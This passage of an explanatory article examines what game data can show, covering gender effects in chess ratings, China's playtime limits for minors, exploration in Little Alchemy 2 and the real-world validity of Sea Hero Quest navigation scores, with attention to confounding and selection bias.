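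However, the number of analyses on each side does not show which side is right. If age is a confounder, analyses that omit it are biased, and a researcher could make them the majority by adding more choices unrelated to age. The best reason to believe the commentaries is that young players' ratings are known to lag behind their skill, and adjusting for age changes the result in the direction this lag predicts.

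*Gender, competition, and performance* (Backus, Cubel and colleagues, 2023), a study by economists, reached a similar conclusion with a different sample of 28,799 games, played at major tournaments in 2012 and 2013 by 2,504 players rated at least 2000. Players choose which tournaments to enter, but the organisers usually decide whom they play. After the researchers adjusted for the share of men at an event and the two players' average rating, men and women were about equally likely to face a man. Players scored 0.03 points less per game against men than against women, and the estimate changed little across 25 versions of the analysis.

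De Sousa and Hollard later published a revised version of their study, *From Micro to Macro Gender Differences*. It compares a woman's score against a man with her score against a woman of the same rating, age and country, and finds that the score against the man is about 2% lower. The four estimates are easier to compare on a common scale:

| Study | Adjusts for opponent's age | Change in a woman's score per game against men | Equivalent in rating points |
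|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford | No | +0.014 | +10 |
| De Sousa and Hollard, 2015 | Yes | −0.02 | −20 |
| Backus and colleagues | Yes | −0.03 | −25 |
| *From Micro to Macro Gender Differences* | Yes | −0.01 | −7 |

The studies that adjust for age agree on the direction, but the largest estimate is more than three times the smallest.

### When ratings already include the effect

All four studies measure results against ratings, and a woman's rating depends partly on her past games against men. If she underperforms in those games, her rating falls, which lowers the score the formula predicts for her in later games.

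Suppose a group of men and women are equally strong against their own gender, but the women play 30 points below their strength against men. Everybody starts with a rating of 1800. In games between two women, one gains what the other loses, so the women's average rating does not change. In mixed games, women score about 46% instead of the expected 50%, so their average rating falls relative to the men's until the two are 30 points apart. The rating formula then predicts the 46% that women actually score against men. A researcher who compares results with ratings finds no shortfall, although every woman still plays worse against men than against women.

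Real ratings probably hide only part of such an effect, because new players keep arriving and strengths keep changing. Women also play many of their games in women's events, which do not adjust their ratings relative to men's. Smerdon and colleagues raise this problem themselves and, as Doggers reports, are pessimistic about using ratings for future research of this kind. The problem probably makes estimates from ratings too small, but it cannot explain Stafford's result, because it shrinks a handicap towards zero and does not turn it into an advantage.

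Separate women's events could also bias the estimates in the other direction. If women play mostly each other, their ratings may drift too high compared with men's, making them seem to underperform in mixed games. De Sousa and Hollard tested this by comparing women who played mostly against women with those who played mostly against men. The first group had a smaller shortfall, whereas inflated ratings would have produced a larger one.

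### Judging the moves instead of the results

Since every game has two players, results alone cannot show whether women play worse against men or men play better against women. Backus and colleagues therefore had a chess engine evaluate moves 15 to 30 of each game. They measured each player's error as the average difference in value between the engine's preferred move and the move played, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Comparing a woman's errors against men with her errors against women also depends much less on accurate ratings, because an underrated player is equally underrated against both.

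Women's errors were about 11% larger against men than against women (95% interval 5% to 17%), while men played equally well against either. Men resigned about 8% earlier against men than against women, so they gave women more chances to go wrong in positions they would have conceded to a man. The error finding comes from only 455 women, and in nearly half of 25 alternative analyses the interval included zero.

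A recent preprint with a much larger sample, *No evidence for meaningful stereotype threat effects in tournament chess players*, came to a different conclusion. It covers moves from 118,053 games by 29,864 players. It tests whether the opponent's gender affects women's performance differently from men's, whether mixed games are more aggressive and whether women do better in women-only tournaments. It also tests whether these effects vary with gender inequality in the player's country, the player's year of birth or the year of the game. The preprint reports that every effect was too small to matter.

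To reach that conclusion, the researchers used equivalence testing. An ordinary significance test asks whether the data rule out an effect of exactly zero. If they don't, the effect may be absent, or the study may simply be too small to detect it. In an equivalence test, researchers first choose the smallest effect they would consider important, in this case 0.10 in either direction on a standardised scale. They then test whether the data rule out effects that large. In practice, this means checking whether a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.10 and +0.10. Three invented results show how the two tests differ:

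| Estimate | 90% interval | Rules out zero? | Rules out effects of 0.10 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | −0.19 to 0.13 | No | No |
| −0.01 | −0.04 to 0.02 | No | Yes |
| −0.06 | −0.08 to −0.04 | Yes | Yes |

The study in the top row is too small to support any conclusion. The middle row is good evidence that any effect is tiny. In the bottom row, the effect is real but smaller than the researchers consider important.

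The conclusion therefore depends on the bounds. If they are measured in standard deviations of the outcome, as is common, the disputed effects would mostly fall inside them. In Backus and colleagues' sample, women's scores had a standard deviation of 0.42 points per game, so a loss of 0.03 points is about 0.07 standard deviations, and an 11% increase in women's average error is roughly 0.09. A woman could lose four points in every hundred games because her opponents are men, and the effect would still fall just inside these bounds.

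The preprint and the earlier studies may thus disagree less about the size of the effect than about whether an effect of that size matters. The preprint is good evidence against a large effect, such as the one in Maass and colleagues' experiment. Its finding that the effects do not vary meaningfully with gender inequality also counts against stereotype threat, which should have more effect where the stereotype is stronger. Likewise, the shortfall De Sousa and Hollard found was about as large in the most gender-equal countries as elsewhere. Women may therefore do slightly worse against men for some reason other than stereotype threat.

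### Changing the opponent's apparent gender

Researchers cannot use tournament records to separate the effect of an opponent's gender from everything else that differs between male and female opponents. In an online game, they can change the opponent's displayed name while keeping everything else the same.

One later experiment used a computer program as the opponent. Players on an international chess site accepted a short, unrated game against what they took to be a person with a male or female nickname. The program was set to the strength of an average player and played equally well under both names. People lost 37 of 50 games against the female nickname and 27 of 50 against the male one. Against the female nickname, their moves lost 29% more value on average, and they made 60% more mistakes and 46% more blunders.

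The experiment did not record players' gender, but most people on chess sites are men, so the result supports Stafford's suggestion that men play worse against women. It is less consistent with Backus and colleagues, who found that men's errors did not depend on the opponent's gender. Strong players in a serious tournament may take every opponent seriously, whereas the players in the experiment were rated 1795 at most and had nothing at stake.

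The sample is also small. The difference in losses is 20 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 38. If players could see the nickname before accepting the game, each nickname may have attracted different opponents. For example, weaker players might have been more willing to play someone with a female name. The researchers could have avoided this by showing the nickname only after players accepted.

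Neither this experiment nor the one by Maass and colleagues reproduces the situation in the tournament records. Maass and colleagues reminded women of the stereotype when telling them that their opponent was a man, so either could have caused the drop. A closer test would have women of tournament strength play rated online games against opponents of known strength who are randomly assigned male or female names, with no mention of stereotypes. Detecting a change of 0.03 points per game with 80% power would take about 6,000 games, half with each kind of name.

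### Whether a small difference could matter

An average woman's rating is about 120 points below an average man's. In an article about their published study, De Sousa and Hollard estimate that women underperform by 7 rating points when they play men. That is far too little to explain the gap directly, but they argue that the effect could accumulate. In their model, men and women start with equal ability and learn how good they are from their results. Women lose slightly more often than their ability predicts, conclude that they have less talent, practise less and are more likely to give up. The model shows how a small handicap could grow, but this result depends on its assumptions about how players react to losing, and the game records do not contain players' beliefs about their own ability.

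The preprint suggests that participation rates may explain more of the gap. Far more men than women play chess, and the best player in a large group is likely to be better than the best in a small one, even if both groups have the same average. This helps explain why so few women are near the top, but not why the average woman has a lower rating.

The gap in average ratings appears early. *What 106,000 Young Chess Players Reveal About Gender Gaps in Education* (McLellan, 2026) describes a study of American players aged 3 to 15. Girls' first established ratings, which players receive after 25 games, were already 125 to 150 points below boys'. Girls and boys then improved at the same rate. Girls had higher ratings in areas where more girls played, although such areas may also have better school chess programmes. *No stereotype threat effect in international chess* (Stafford, 2016) found no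 such link with the share of women among a country's players.

McLellan concludes that whatever causes the gap must act before children enter competitions. But girls made up only 14% to 18% of these players, so most of a girl's first 25 games were probably against boys. If girls play worse against boys, their first rating already includes the effect. A handicap of 60 points, roughly what the 83% figure from the school tournaments implies, would account for almost half of the gap, while one of 7 points would account for about a twentieth.

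## China's limits on playing time

The chess researchers had to adjust for age, ratings and other factors that might mislead them, and could never be sure they had covered everything. Researchers can instead study the effects of a rule imposed from outside. From 1 November 2019, the Chinese government limited players under 18 to 1.5 hours of online games a day, or 3 hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Game companies had to check players' identities and enforce the limits. In September 2021 the government cut the allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and public holidays only.

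### Why an outside rule helps

If a log with linked surveys shows that teenagers who play four hours a day sleep worse than those who play one, gaming may be keeping the heavy players awake, or they may be playing because they can't sleep. Comparing the two groups cannot separate these explanations, because the players chose their own hours. The Chinese rule applied to all minors on the same date, for reasons unrelated to any one player's sleep. If minors' sleep improved just after that date, the rule would be a plausible cause.

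Playing time can also change for reasons other than the rule, so researchers need a comparison group that the rule didn't cover. Suppose 17-year-olds played 10 hours a week before the rule and 6 after it, while 18-year-olds went from 11 to 10. The estimated effect is a reduction of 3 hours a week, which is the younger group's 4-hour fall minus the older group's 1-hour fall. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. It also requires knowing which players are 17 and which are 18.

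### Two billion profiles, before and after

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, tested whether the 2019 rule worked. They used data from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games and whose analytics service records how long people play. The records covered play from internet addresses in mainland China from 16 August 2019 to 16 January 2020, 11 weeks on either side of the rule. The researchers chose the end date to avoid the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

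The data contain 7.04 billion hours of play, about 1.2 million game identifiers and 2.49 billion player profiles. There are more profiles than people in China because each person gets a separate profile in every game. Zendle and colleagues counted a profile as playing heavily in a given week if it logged at least four hours a day on at least six days. Someone who played three games for two hours each every day would not count as a heavy player.

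Reviewers asked for the same analysis of the stricter 2021 rule. Neither rule was followed by a fall:

| | 11 weeks before | 11 weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 rule: heavy play | 0.77% | 0.88% |
| 2019 rule: average hours a week | 1.64 | 1.76 |
| 2021 rule: heavy play | 0.44% | 0.59% |
| 2021 rule: average hours a week | 1.29 | 1.51 |

After the 2019 rule, the odds of heavy play were 1.14 times as high as before (95% interval 1.139 to 1.141). With so many profiles, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the researchers had decided in advance to treat only a doubling or halving of the odds as meaningful. They therefore reported no credible evidence that heavy play fell overall, and did not claim that the rule had increased it.

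They also followed 10,000 profiles that had played in China before the rule and were active in all 22 weeks, wherever they appeared to be afterwards. The sample therefore included players who used a virtual private network to appear to be abroad. Allowing for a general decline in play over time, these profiles were also more likely to play heavily after the rule, with an odds ratio of 1.25. But requiring activity in every week excluded minors who gave up a game because of the rule, who are some of the people on whom it would have worked best.

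### How a real effect could disappear

The Unity data do not include players' ages. Most players are adults, so a large effect on minors could be hard to see in the total. Suppose minors hold 10% of accounts, everyone starts with the same rate of heavy play, and the rule halves the rate among minors. Per million accounts, the numbers playing heavily would be:

| | Before | After, if adults don't change | After, matching the observed total |
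|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 770 | 385 | 385 |
| 900,000 adults | 6,930 | 6,930 | 8,415 |
| Everyone | 7,700 (0.77%) | 7,315 (0.73%) | 8,800 (0.88%) |

The overall rate of heavy play falls by only 5%. This percentage fall equals minors' share of heavy players multiplied by the percentage fall in minors' rate. If minors were twice as likely as adults to play heavily, they would make up 18% of heavy players, and halving their rate would lower the overall rate by 9%.

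The observed rise is compatible with a rule that halved heavy play among minors if heavy play among adults rose by 21% (last column). A rise of that size is plausible. Zendle and colleagues compared 50 countries and territories over the same weeks and found that heavy play increased more in Belgium, Poland, Russia, Sweden and Ukraine than in China.

The threshold set in advance, a halving of the overall rate of heavy play, makes the problem worse. A minor who obeyed the 2019 rule could not be a heavy player, so perfect compliance would have removed all heavy play by minors. With minors at 10% of heavy players, that would have lowered the overall rate by only 10%. The rule could have reached the threshold by itself only if minors made up at least half of all heavy players.

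Ordinary variation from week to week is also larger than the effect in the example. In the first six weeks of the rule, the odds of heavy play were 1% to 9% lower than in the last week before it, but ranged from 3% lower to 6% higher than in the week of 11 October. Before the rule, heavy play was most common in the second half of August and around the October national holiday. It was even more common in mid-January, in the last week of the data. Zendle and colleagues checked public holidays and found six before the rule and one after. This should have exaggerated any fall in heavy play, so holidays cannot explain why none appeared.

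### Borrowed accounts and smaller games

Some minors also used an adult's account, which the researchers suggest could make the adult's play look heavier. If a father plays for two hours a day and his daughter moves her two and a half hours of daily play to his account, it looks like a heavy player's account although neither of them plays more than before. The number of new accounts did not rise after the rule, which is evidence against minors opening extra accounts but is what one would expect if they borrowed existing ones.

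Zendle and colleagues think that Unity's data mainly cover small, independent developers, for whom checking every player's age may be impractical. Large companies had more resources and more reason to comply. Tencent (2021), China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of the time spent on its domestic games in September 2020 and 0.7% a year later, just after the stricter rule took effect. These figures are self-reported by a company that had to comply, and they presumably count minors on undetected borrowed accounts as adults. But if minors left the big games, some may have moved to the small ones in Unity's data, so the rule could have reduced gaming overall while increasing it in the games that Zendle and colleagues studied.

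### The dispute over the conclusion

Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that heavy gaming fell among minors and rose among adults. They still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Two of them were less cautious in a policy summary, *No Evidence of Reduction in Heavy Gaming Following Chinese Playtime Mandates* (Zendle and Drachen, 2023), which states that the regulation "did not lead to a significant reduction in heavy gaming".

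Karhulahti and colleagues argue that without players' ages, the study could not identify the effect on minors even in principle. *Collabra: Psychology* accepted their reply, *Zendle et al. (2023) cannot support its claims due to a flawed design*, after *Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the study, rejected their criticism. Karhulahti and colleagues want *Nature Human Behaviour* to publish an Expression of Concern, a formal warning to readers about a paper.

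The critics are right about the effect on minors, but the data do support the narrower conclusion that heavy play did not fall by anywhere near half across the games Unity records. This matters to anyone who expected the rule to transform gaming in general, which a rule aimed at minors was never likely to do.

### Studies that know who the minors are

Several later studies of the 2021 rule used surveys, which measure playing time less precisely than logs but record age. *Restricting Video Games in China* (Wang, 2026) used a national household survey to compare 16- and 17-year-olds with 18- and 19-year-olds. The estimates come from Wang's working paper and are based on interviews in 2020 and 2022. Among high-school students, the share who played any games fell by 10 to 11 percentage points more for minors than for adults, from an average of 58%. Total internet use fell by about 56 minutes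 a day more, from 259 minutes. In the full sample, which included people outside high school, the fall in gaming was small and not statistically significant.

The Unity data did not allow this difference-in-differences comparison, which suggests that the 2021 rule did reduce gaming by minors. The published version describes compliance as "substantial but incomplete". It finds no detectable short-run improvement in school results and no clear increase in study time.

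The estimates are uncertain because the survey has fewer than a thousand people of this age per round, and minors may hide gaming that now breaks the rules. The fall in internet use is also surprisingly large, given that full compliance would, by Wang's calculation, have cut a typical student's gaming by about 48 minutes a day, and many students replaced games with other online activities. The difference may be due to chance or to something else that changed for minors over those two years.

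Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, surveyed 430 adolescents who said they had played for at least two hours a day before the 2021 rule. When the rule stopped them from playing, 14% used a relative's identity, 3% rented an account and 59% watched short videos. Xiao (2025), who was also one of Zendle's co-authors, pointed out in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time* that the 2019 limits already applied to these adolescents. They had therefore broken the earlier rule, and their behaviour is a poor guide to how minors in general responded.

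In their reply, *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (2025), Zhou and colleagues extended the analysis to 2,715 adolescents. They reported 93.6% compliance and a fall in average gaming from 60 to 44 minutes a day. At 44 minutes a day, an adolescent plays about five hours a week, while the rule allows only three in a week without public holidays. The researchers note that the reported time may include offline games, which the rule does not cover. If it does not include them, many of the adolescents counted as compliant exceeded the limit.

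Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, followed 459 rural adolescents for a year. Weekly gaming fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours among those whose initial questionnaire answers suggested smartphone addiction, and from 2.7 to 2.4 hours among the rest. The study had no comparison group outside the rule, and the adolescents were a year older by the end. People chosen for high scores, like the lucky Axon players, also tend to score lower the next time, which may partly explain the larger fall in the first group.

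Another approach is to compare games with other apps. In *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, Wang used estimated downloads and revenue from Apple's app store in China, and found that games declined after September 2021 while social media and e-book apps grew. This comparison exaggerates the effect on games if players switched to the other apps. If games lose ten million users and other apps gain them, the gap between the two groups changes by twenty million.

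*China declares underage gaming ban effective* (The China Project, 2022) reports that by late 2022 the country's main gaming industry association had announced that underage gaming addiction was "basically resolved". The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the 2021 rule probably reduced minors' gaming, though some minors got round it and many watched videos instead. The effect of the 2019 rule remains unknown.

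### Linking logs to people

Linked data, which join each person's game records to their survey answers, would supply what the Unity data lack. *Open Play*, by Ballou, Földes and colleagues, provides such a dataset. American and British players agreed to connect their accounts on up to five platforms, including Nintendo, Steam and Xbox. The cleaned data cover 1.5 million hours of play across 10,475 titles. Over 12 weeks, participants also answered regular surveys on their sleep, mood, motivation and wellbeing, and some took attention tests.

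Researchers can therefore see a person's age and follow that person across games and platforms, so a move from a large game to a small one no longer looks like one player leaving and another arriving. They also know roughly what they miss. The data omit PlayStation, games on Nintendo consoles from other publishers and most phone play, and they cannot show when someone else is using a participant's account.

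Requiring consent makes a sample more selective. The team screened 34,922 people, of whom 2,544 (about 7%) qualified. Not all the others refused to share their records, since participants also had to be aged 18 to 40, play mostly on the included platforms and have played within the past two weeks. Of those who qualified, 1,978 completed at least one survey, and participants skipped more than half of the daily surveys.

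Willingness to share data can create a false association. Imagine 1,000 heavy players and 1,000 light players, with half of each group unhappy. If 5% of the unhappy heavy players and 10% of everyone else agree to take part, the sample will contain 50 happy and 25 unhappy heavy players, but 50 happy and 50 unhappy light players. Heavy players will look happier than light players, although they are not. Meng's identity can be used to calculate the size of such errors only if the correlation between taking part and the outcome is known. Ballou and colleagues say they cannot tell how representative their sample is, because nobody has good data on how adults in general play.

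Open Play could not have tested the Chinese rule, since it excludes minors. Asking Chinese teenagers for their records would create a worse selection problem, because those who broke the rule would have the most reason to refuse. But game companies in China already have to check players' ages. If they marked each anonymous profile as under or over 18, researchers could compare minors with adults without learning who anyone was. Ages in years would also let them compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds. A borrowed account would show its owner's age, so researchers would also need a household survey to estimate how many minors play on adults' accounts.

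## Testing game results outside the game: Little Alchemy 2 and Sea Hero Quest

Even when researchers know everything relevant about who the players are, a pattern found in a game may not hold elsewhere. Researchers can check this in three ways. Repeating the task in a laboratory shows whether the pattern depends on the conditions of ordinary play, such as players choosing when to quit. Using a similar task outside the game shows whether the game measures an ability that people use elsewhere. Testing a different population, such as older adults, shows whether the result is specific to the original players. A finding can pass one check and fail another, or only partly pass a single check. In four-in-a-row, players in the laboratory and on the app both came to plan further ahead, but only the app players got better at judging positions.

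### Exploring without a reward

In Little Alchemy 2, which Jakub Koziol released in 2017, players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements two at a time. Fire and earth make lava, and lava and sea make primordial soup, an early step towards making life and then human. Each new element stays in the player's inventory. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs (1.3%) make anything. Nobody pays the players or sets them a target.

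Brändle, Stocks and colleagues used the game to study how people explore when they have so many options (*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, 2023). With Koziol's help, they obtained the records of 29,493 people who started playing in the first three weeks of June 2019 and consented to research use of their data. These players tried 4,691,033 combinations, not counting repeats. The average player tried 158 and ended with 51 elements, but 563 people, fewer than 2% of the players, tried more than 1,000 each and together made at least 12% of the choices.

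Psychologists have mostly studied exploration with simple tasks in which people choose repeatedly between a few options with unknown payoffs. In those tasks, people often favour options they have tried less. Brändle and colleagues expressed this idea, called uncertainty-guided exploration, as

value of an element = √(log T / (t + 1))

where T is the number of combinations the player has tried so far and t is how often the player has used this element. At any moment, an element the player has never used is worth three times as much as one they have used eight times.

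Their rival idea was empowerment, which means favouring actions that open up more possible actions. In this game, an element's empowerment is the number of different elements it can produce when combined with others. The human element can produce 83, and alien only one, a UFO. Before trying a combination, players don't know whether it will work or what it will make, so the model multiplies the empowerment of each possible result by the probability of getting that result. In this example, the counts for human and alien are real and everything else is invented.

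| Combination | Chance of working | Result | Empowerment of the result | Expected empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life and clay | 40% | Human | 83 | 33.2 |
| Life and space | 40% | Alien | 1 | 0.4 |
| Two familiar elements | 90% | Another element | 10 | 9.0 |

Someone who only wants the next attempt to succeed should choose the last row and have no preference between the other two, while someone who wants empowerment should choose life and clay.

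Players can't see the game's list of combinations, so the researchers had to approximate what an ordinary person would guess. They represented each element's name by numbers that capture how Wikipedia articles use the word. Using part of the game's list, they trained one neural network to predict from these numbers whether a combination would work, and another to predict what it would make. The networks then predicted the rest of the list. The empowerment values calculated from these predictions correlated at 0.83 with the true ones, so the model probably predicts this particular game's combinations better than a newcomer could. In a separate experiment, however, its predictions matched people's intuitions well.

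### Whether players want empowerment or just success

Brändle and colleagues paired each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried, and tested which model better distinguished the two. Empowerment had a coefficient of 0.38 and uncertainty 0.22, so both helped predict choices, and empowerment helped more. The uncertainty result is less secure because the method could not fully distinguish uncertainty-guided exploration from random choice.

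Players were also more likely to use a new element immediately if it could produce many others. They were more likely to keep playing after making such an element, and more likely to stop after successfully making one that could produce few others. The researchers suggest that players like to "end on a high", as the Axon players seemed to.

But a preference for empowerment is hard to separate from a preference for combinations that look likely to work, because a combination that fails produces nothing and so has no empowerment. When the researchers compared only pairs in which both combinations worked or both failed, empowerment still predicted choices, but its coefficient was 0.08. In another analysis that adjusted for the predicted chance of success, it was 0.12. These analyses used different versions of the empowerment model, so their coefficients are only roughly comparable with 0.38,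 but much of the apparent preference for empowerment seems to have been a preference for combinations that looked likely to work.

The strongest pattern was that players reused elements they had just used (coefficient 1.76). Part of this comes from the game's design, since elements from a failed attempt stay in the play area. The effect of empowerment remained after the researchers adjusted for this reuse.

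### Scrambled pictures and paid players

The researchers then built two versions of the game for an online experiment, both using the original Little Alchemy's combinations, cut down to 345 elements. Tiny Alchemy kept the pictures and names. Tiny Pixels scrambled the pixels in each picture and replaced the names with nonsense words such as Vode and Froint, so players could not use what they knew about the world.

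| | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 97 | 98 |
| Average combinations tried | 466 | 159 |
| Average elements found | 89 | 28 |
| Coefficient for empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Coefficient for uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The log could not have provided this comparison because everyone in it saw the same pictures and names. The result shows that people's choices depended on what the elements mean, not just on how the combinations fit together. But scrambling also prevented people from guessing which combinations would work, so the result does not show that they want empowerment more than success. A version of Tiny Pixels could show players several combinations, each with its chance of working and the number of elements its result would open up. Players who want empowerment should then seek it even when the pictures are meaningless.

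The experiment also paid people 10 cents for each new element, while the players in the log received nothing. Payment made empowerment a way to earn money, because an element that can produce 30 others could bring in three dollars. A participant who cared only about money should still want such an element, so Tiny Alchemy provides no evidence that people enjoy opening up possibilities for its own sake. That claim depends on the log. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that they had no unpaid version of the scrambled game and could not tell how payment affected people there.

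Payment can also change how people play a game. In Skill Lab, a set of short games for measuring mental abilities, paid players exploited flaws in the games, while volunteers did not. Someone earning money per element has a reason to look for shortcuts, and a high score may then measure skill at finding them. When participants in a laboratory version are paid, both the setting and the motive change, so either could explain a difference between the laboratory results and the log.

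Even the unpaid players may have wanted empowerment only as a means to an end. Someone who likes collecting elements should also want to make human, because it leads to 83 more. Researchers could separate the two motives by telling people how many attempts they have left. On the final attempt, a collector would gain one element from making either human or alien, but a player who enjoys opening up possibilities might still prefer human. The experiment would need many such pairs so that preferences for particular elements average out.

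Another worry is that the game's combinations reflect the associations of the one person who designed it. Brändle and colleagues reply that their players shared the designer's intuitions and that designers generally make games that people find natural. Evidence from other tasks is more helpful. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* reports that Melnikoff and colleagues also found that adults maximised empowerment, and linked it to "flow", the feeling of effortless mastery. Yiu and colleagues found that children and adults used empowerment as a clue to what causes what.

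### Comparing countries with Sea Hero Quest

Scientists developed Sea Hero Quest to measure how well people find their way, partly because getting lost is an early symptom of Alzheimer's disease. On most levels, players study a map for as long as they like, then steer a boat from memory to a series of numbered buoys. The game records the boat's position twice a second, and a shorter route earns a better score. If a player takes too long, an arrow points to the next buoy. Roughly four million people from 195 countries played the game. The scientists controlled the task, but not who played or for how long.

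*Global Determinants of Navigation Ability* (Coutrot, Silva and colleagues, 2018) compared countries using data from the first 2.5 million players. Countries fell into five geographically related groups, with similar scores within each group. People in richer countries did better on average. Men did better than women, and the difference was larger in countries with more gender inequality. McGill University's *Nordic nations, North Americans and Antipodeans rank top in navigation skills* lists the Nordic countries, North America, Australia and New Zealand among the best performers.

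The comparison excluded most players. According to Northumbria University (2018), the researchers included only people who had given their age, gender and nationality, from countries with at least 500 such players, which left just over half a million people in 57 countries. Because the questions were optional, this group may be more patient or more interested in science than the rest. The data also depend on how long people kept playing. Popular Science's *A popular mobile game is teaching scientists how we navigate our worlds* reports that most players never went beyond one level, and that only about 10% played enough to provide much information on their navigation.

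Selection could also differ between countries. In a poor country, the people with a suitable phone and time for a navigation game were probably richer and better educated than their compatriots. Goodroe, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting real-world navigation performance from a virtual navigation task in older adults*, note that education is associated with better scores in the game. Players in poor countries may therefore score better than their compatriots would, so the game may understate the gap in ability between rich and poor countries. But people in poor countries may also have had worse phones and less practice with video games, which would exaggerate the gap.

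The researchers addressed the second problem by adjusting each player's score for their performance on the tutorial levels, where players can see the goal and only the controls are difficult. This corrects for clumsy steering, but not for unfamiliarity with maps seen from above. Even a perfect correction would not show that wealth makes people better navigators, because rich countries also differ from poor ones in schooling, transport and much else.

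*Entropy of city street networks linked to future spatial navigation ability* (Coutrot, Manley and colleagues, 2020) provides stronger evidence about how the environment shapes navigation, using data on 397,162 people from 38 countries. The researchers measured the entropy of each city's street plan, meaning how irregular it is. Chicago's grid has low entropy and Prague's winding streets have high entropy. People who grew up outside cities navigated better overall. Those from cities with regular plans did better on levels with a regular layout, while those from irregular cities or from outside cities did better on irregular levels.

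A better phone or more patience should help on both kinds of level, so neither easily explains why the advantage depends on the layout. But people did not choose their childhood homes at random, and families who live in grid cities may differ from others in ways that matter. *Separable cognitive and motor decline tracked across adult life-span for goal-directed navigation* reports that researchers found very similar effects of people's backgrounds in a version of the game in which players drive a car through a city instead of steering a boat.

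### From the screen to the street

Coutrot, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual navigation tested on a mobile app is predictive of real-world wayfinding*, tested whether people who do well in Sea Hero Quest also find their way better in real streets. Thirty people in London and 30 in Paris played five levels on a tablet, then walked six routes in neighbourhoods they did not know. Before each route, they had up to a minute to memorise a map showing several doors to find in order. An experimenter then took the map away, and a phone tracked their path by GPS. The researchers divided the distance each person walked by the number of doors they found plus one, so that giving up early did not look like an efficient route.

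After exclusions for GPS problems and one other technical fault, 23 people remained in London and 26 in Paris, all aged 18 to 30. The correlation between distance travelled in the game and in the street was 0.46 in London (95% interval 0.14 to 0.68) and 0.57 in Paris (0.37 to 0.76). If scores follow bell curves, correlations of this size mean that the better of two players in the game would also do better in the street about two times in three. The researchers removed a few outliers, including some people who had travelled far in both tasks, because a few such points can inflate a correlation.

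The correlation with street performance was close to zero for the training level, which requires steering but no navigation, and rose to 0.44 for the hardest level. If familiarity with video games had produced the result, scores on the training level should have predicted street performance too. Participants' weekly hours of gaming did not predict street performance either.

One part of the game did not clearly predict performance in the street. On some levels, players follow a winding river and then choose the direction of their starting point. In the street version, participants followed the experimenter around several corners and pointed back to the start. In Paris, the correlation between game score and pointing error was −0.23 (95% interval −0.51 to 0.08). The correlation should be negative if better players make smaller errors, but the interval includes zero. The game gives only one,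 two or three stars for each answer, so it may be too crude to reveal small differences between people.

The street test supports using the boat levels to rank young adults in one city. It gives much less support for comparing countries, because people in each test shared a city, a tablet and an experimenter, while players around the world did not. A direct check would run the same street test in several countries with very different rankings in the game. Game scores may also exaggerate real gaps. Men's advantage over women was 0.89 standard deviations in the game and 0.59 in the streets, though both figures are very uncertain because so few people were tested.

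### The same test with older people

Coutrot and colleagues had tested mostly students, while an early test for Alzheimer's disease would be used with older people. Goodroe and colleagues repeated the London test with 20 people aged 54 to 74, who had all passed a screening test for cognitive problems. Of the four game levels they analysed, only level 11 predicted performance in the streets, with a correlation of 0.41. The other three correlations were between −0.06 and −0.20.

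They conclude that the game works for older people when its difficulty suits them. The evidence is thin. The 95% interval for level 11 runs from −0.06 to 0.75. Even if the game measured nothing useful, at least one of four independent tests would pass the usual threshold about 19% of the time. Only two of the 20 people finished level 11 before the arrow appeared, so most had help with the navigation the level was supposed to measure.

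The comparison with the younger Londoners is more revealing. This table gives the share of people who finished each game level before the arrow appeared, and the share of doors that people found in time on the streets.

| | Younger group | Older group |
|---|---|---|
| Game, level 6 | 97% | 65% |
| Game, level 11 | 67% | 10% |
| Game, level 16 | 90% | 40% |
| Game, level 43 | 47% | 5% |
| Streets, first route | 99% | 100% |
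| Streets, last route | 74% | 79% |

The older group did far worse than the younger group in the game but about as well in the streets. This bears on one of the project's main findings, the nearly linear decline with age from the early twenties that *Explaining World‐Wide Variation in Navigation Ability from Millions of People* (2023) describes in all 63 countries with enough players. Part of this decline may reflect difficulty with the game itself, such as memorising a map on a small screen and steering at the same time. But the older volunteers had to be able to walk for two hours, and some came from an organisation for active retired people, so they may navigate better than others of their age. The number of doors found is also a coarse measure that could miss a real decline.

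### Who plays games in the first place

Players may differ from other people before they start playing. Vo, Pahlen and colleagues (2024), in *From controllers to cognition*, studied 1,241 adults aged 28 to 49 from two long-running Colorado projects, one on adoptive families and one on twins. The 418 who played video games scored 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations higher on three tests of spatial reasoning than the 823 who did not. The projects had followed the participants since childhood, so the researchers also had their IQ scores from about the age of 16. The future gamers had averaged 112.8 and the others 109.1, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations.

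If IQ at 16 correlated at 0.5 with adult spatial scores, a value chosen for illustration, this head start would predict an adult gap of about 0.16 standard deviations, more than half of the one observed. The rest could come from gaming or from other differences that IQ does not capture. The calculation assumes that the IQ gap came before the gaming, but many of these people probably played games before they were 16, so gaming could have contributed to the IQ gap.

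Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide who plays. Munneke and colleagues describe a study in which people who did not play action games improved on several attention tasks after training on a fast shooting game, while a group that trained on a simple puzzle game did not. Games may therefore improve some abilities as well as attract people who already have them.

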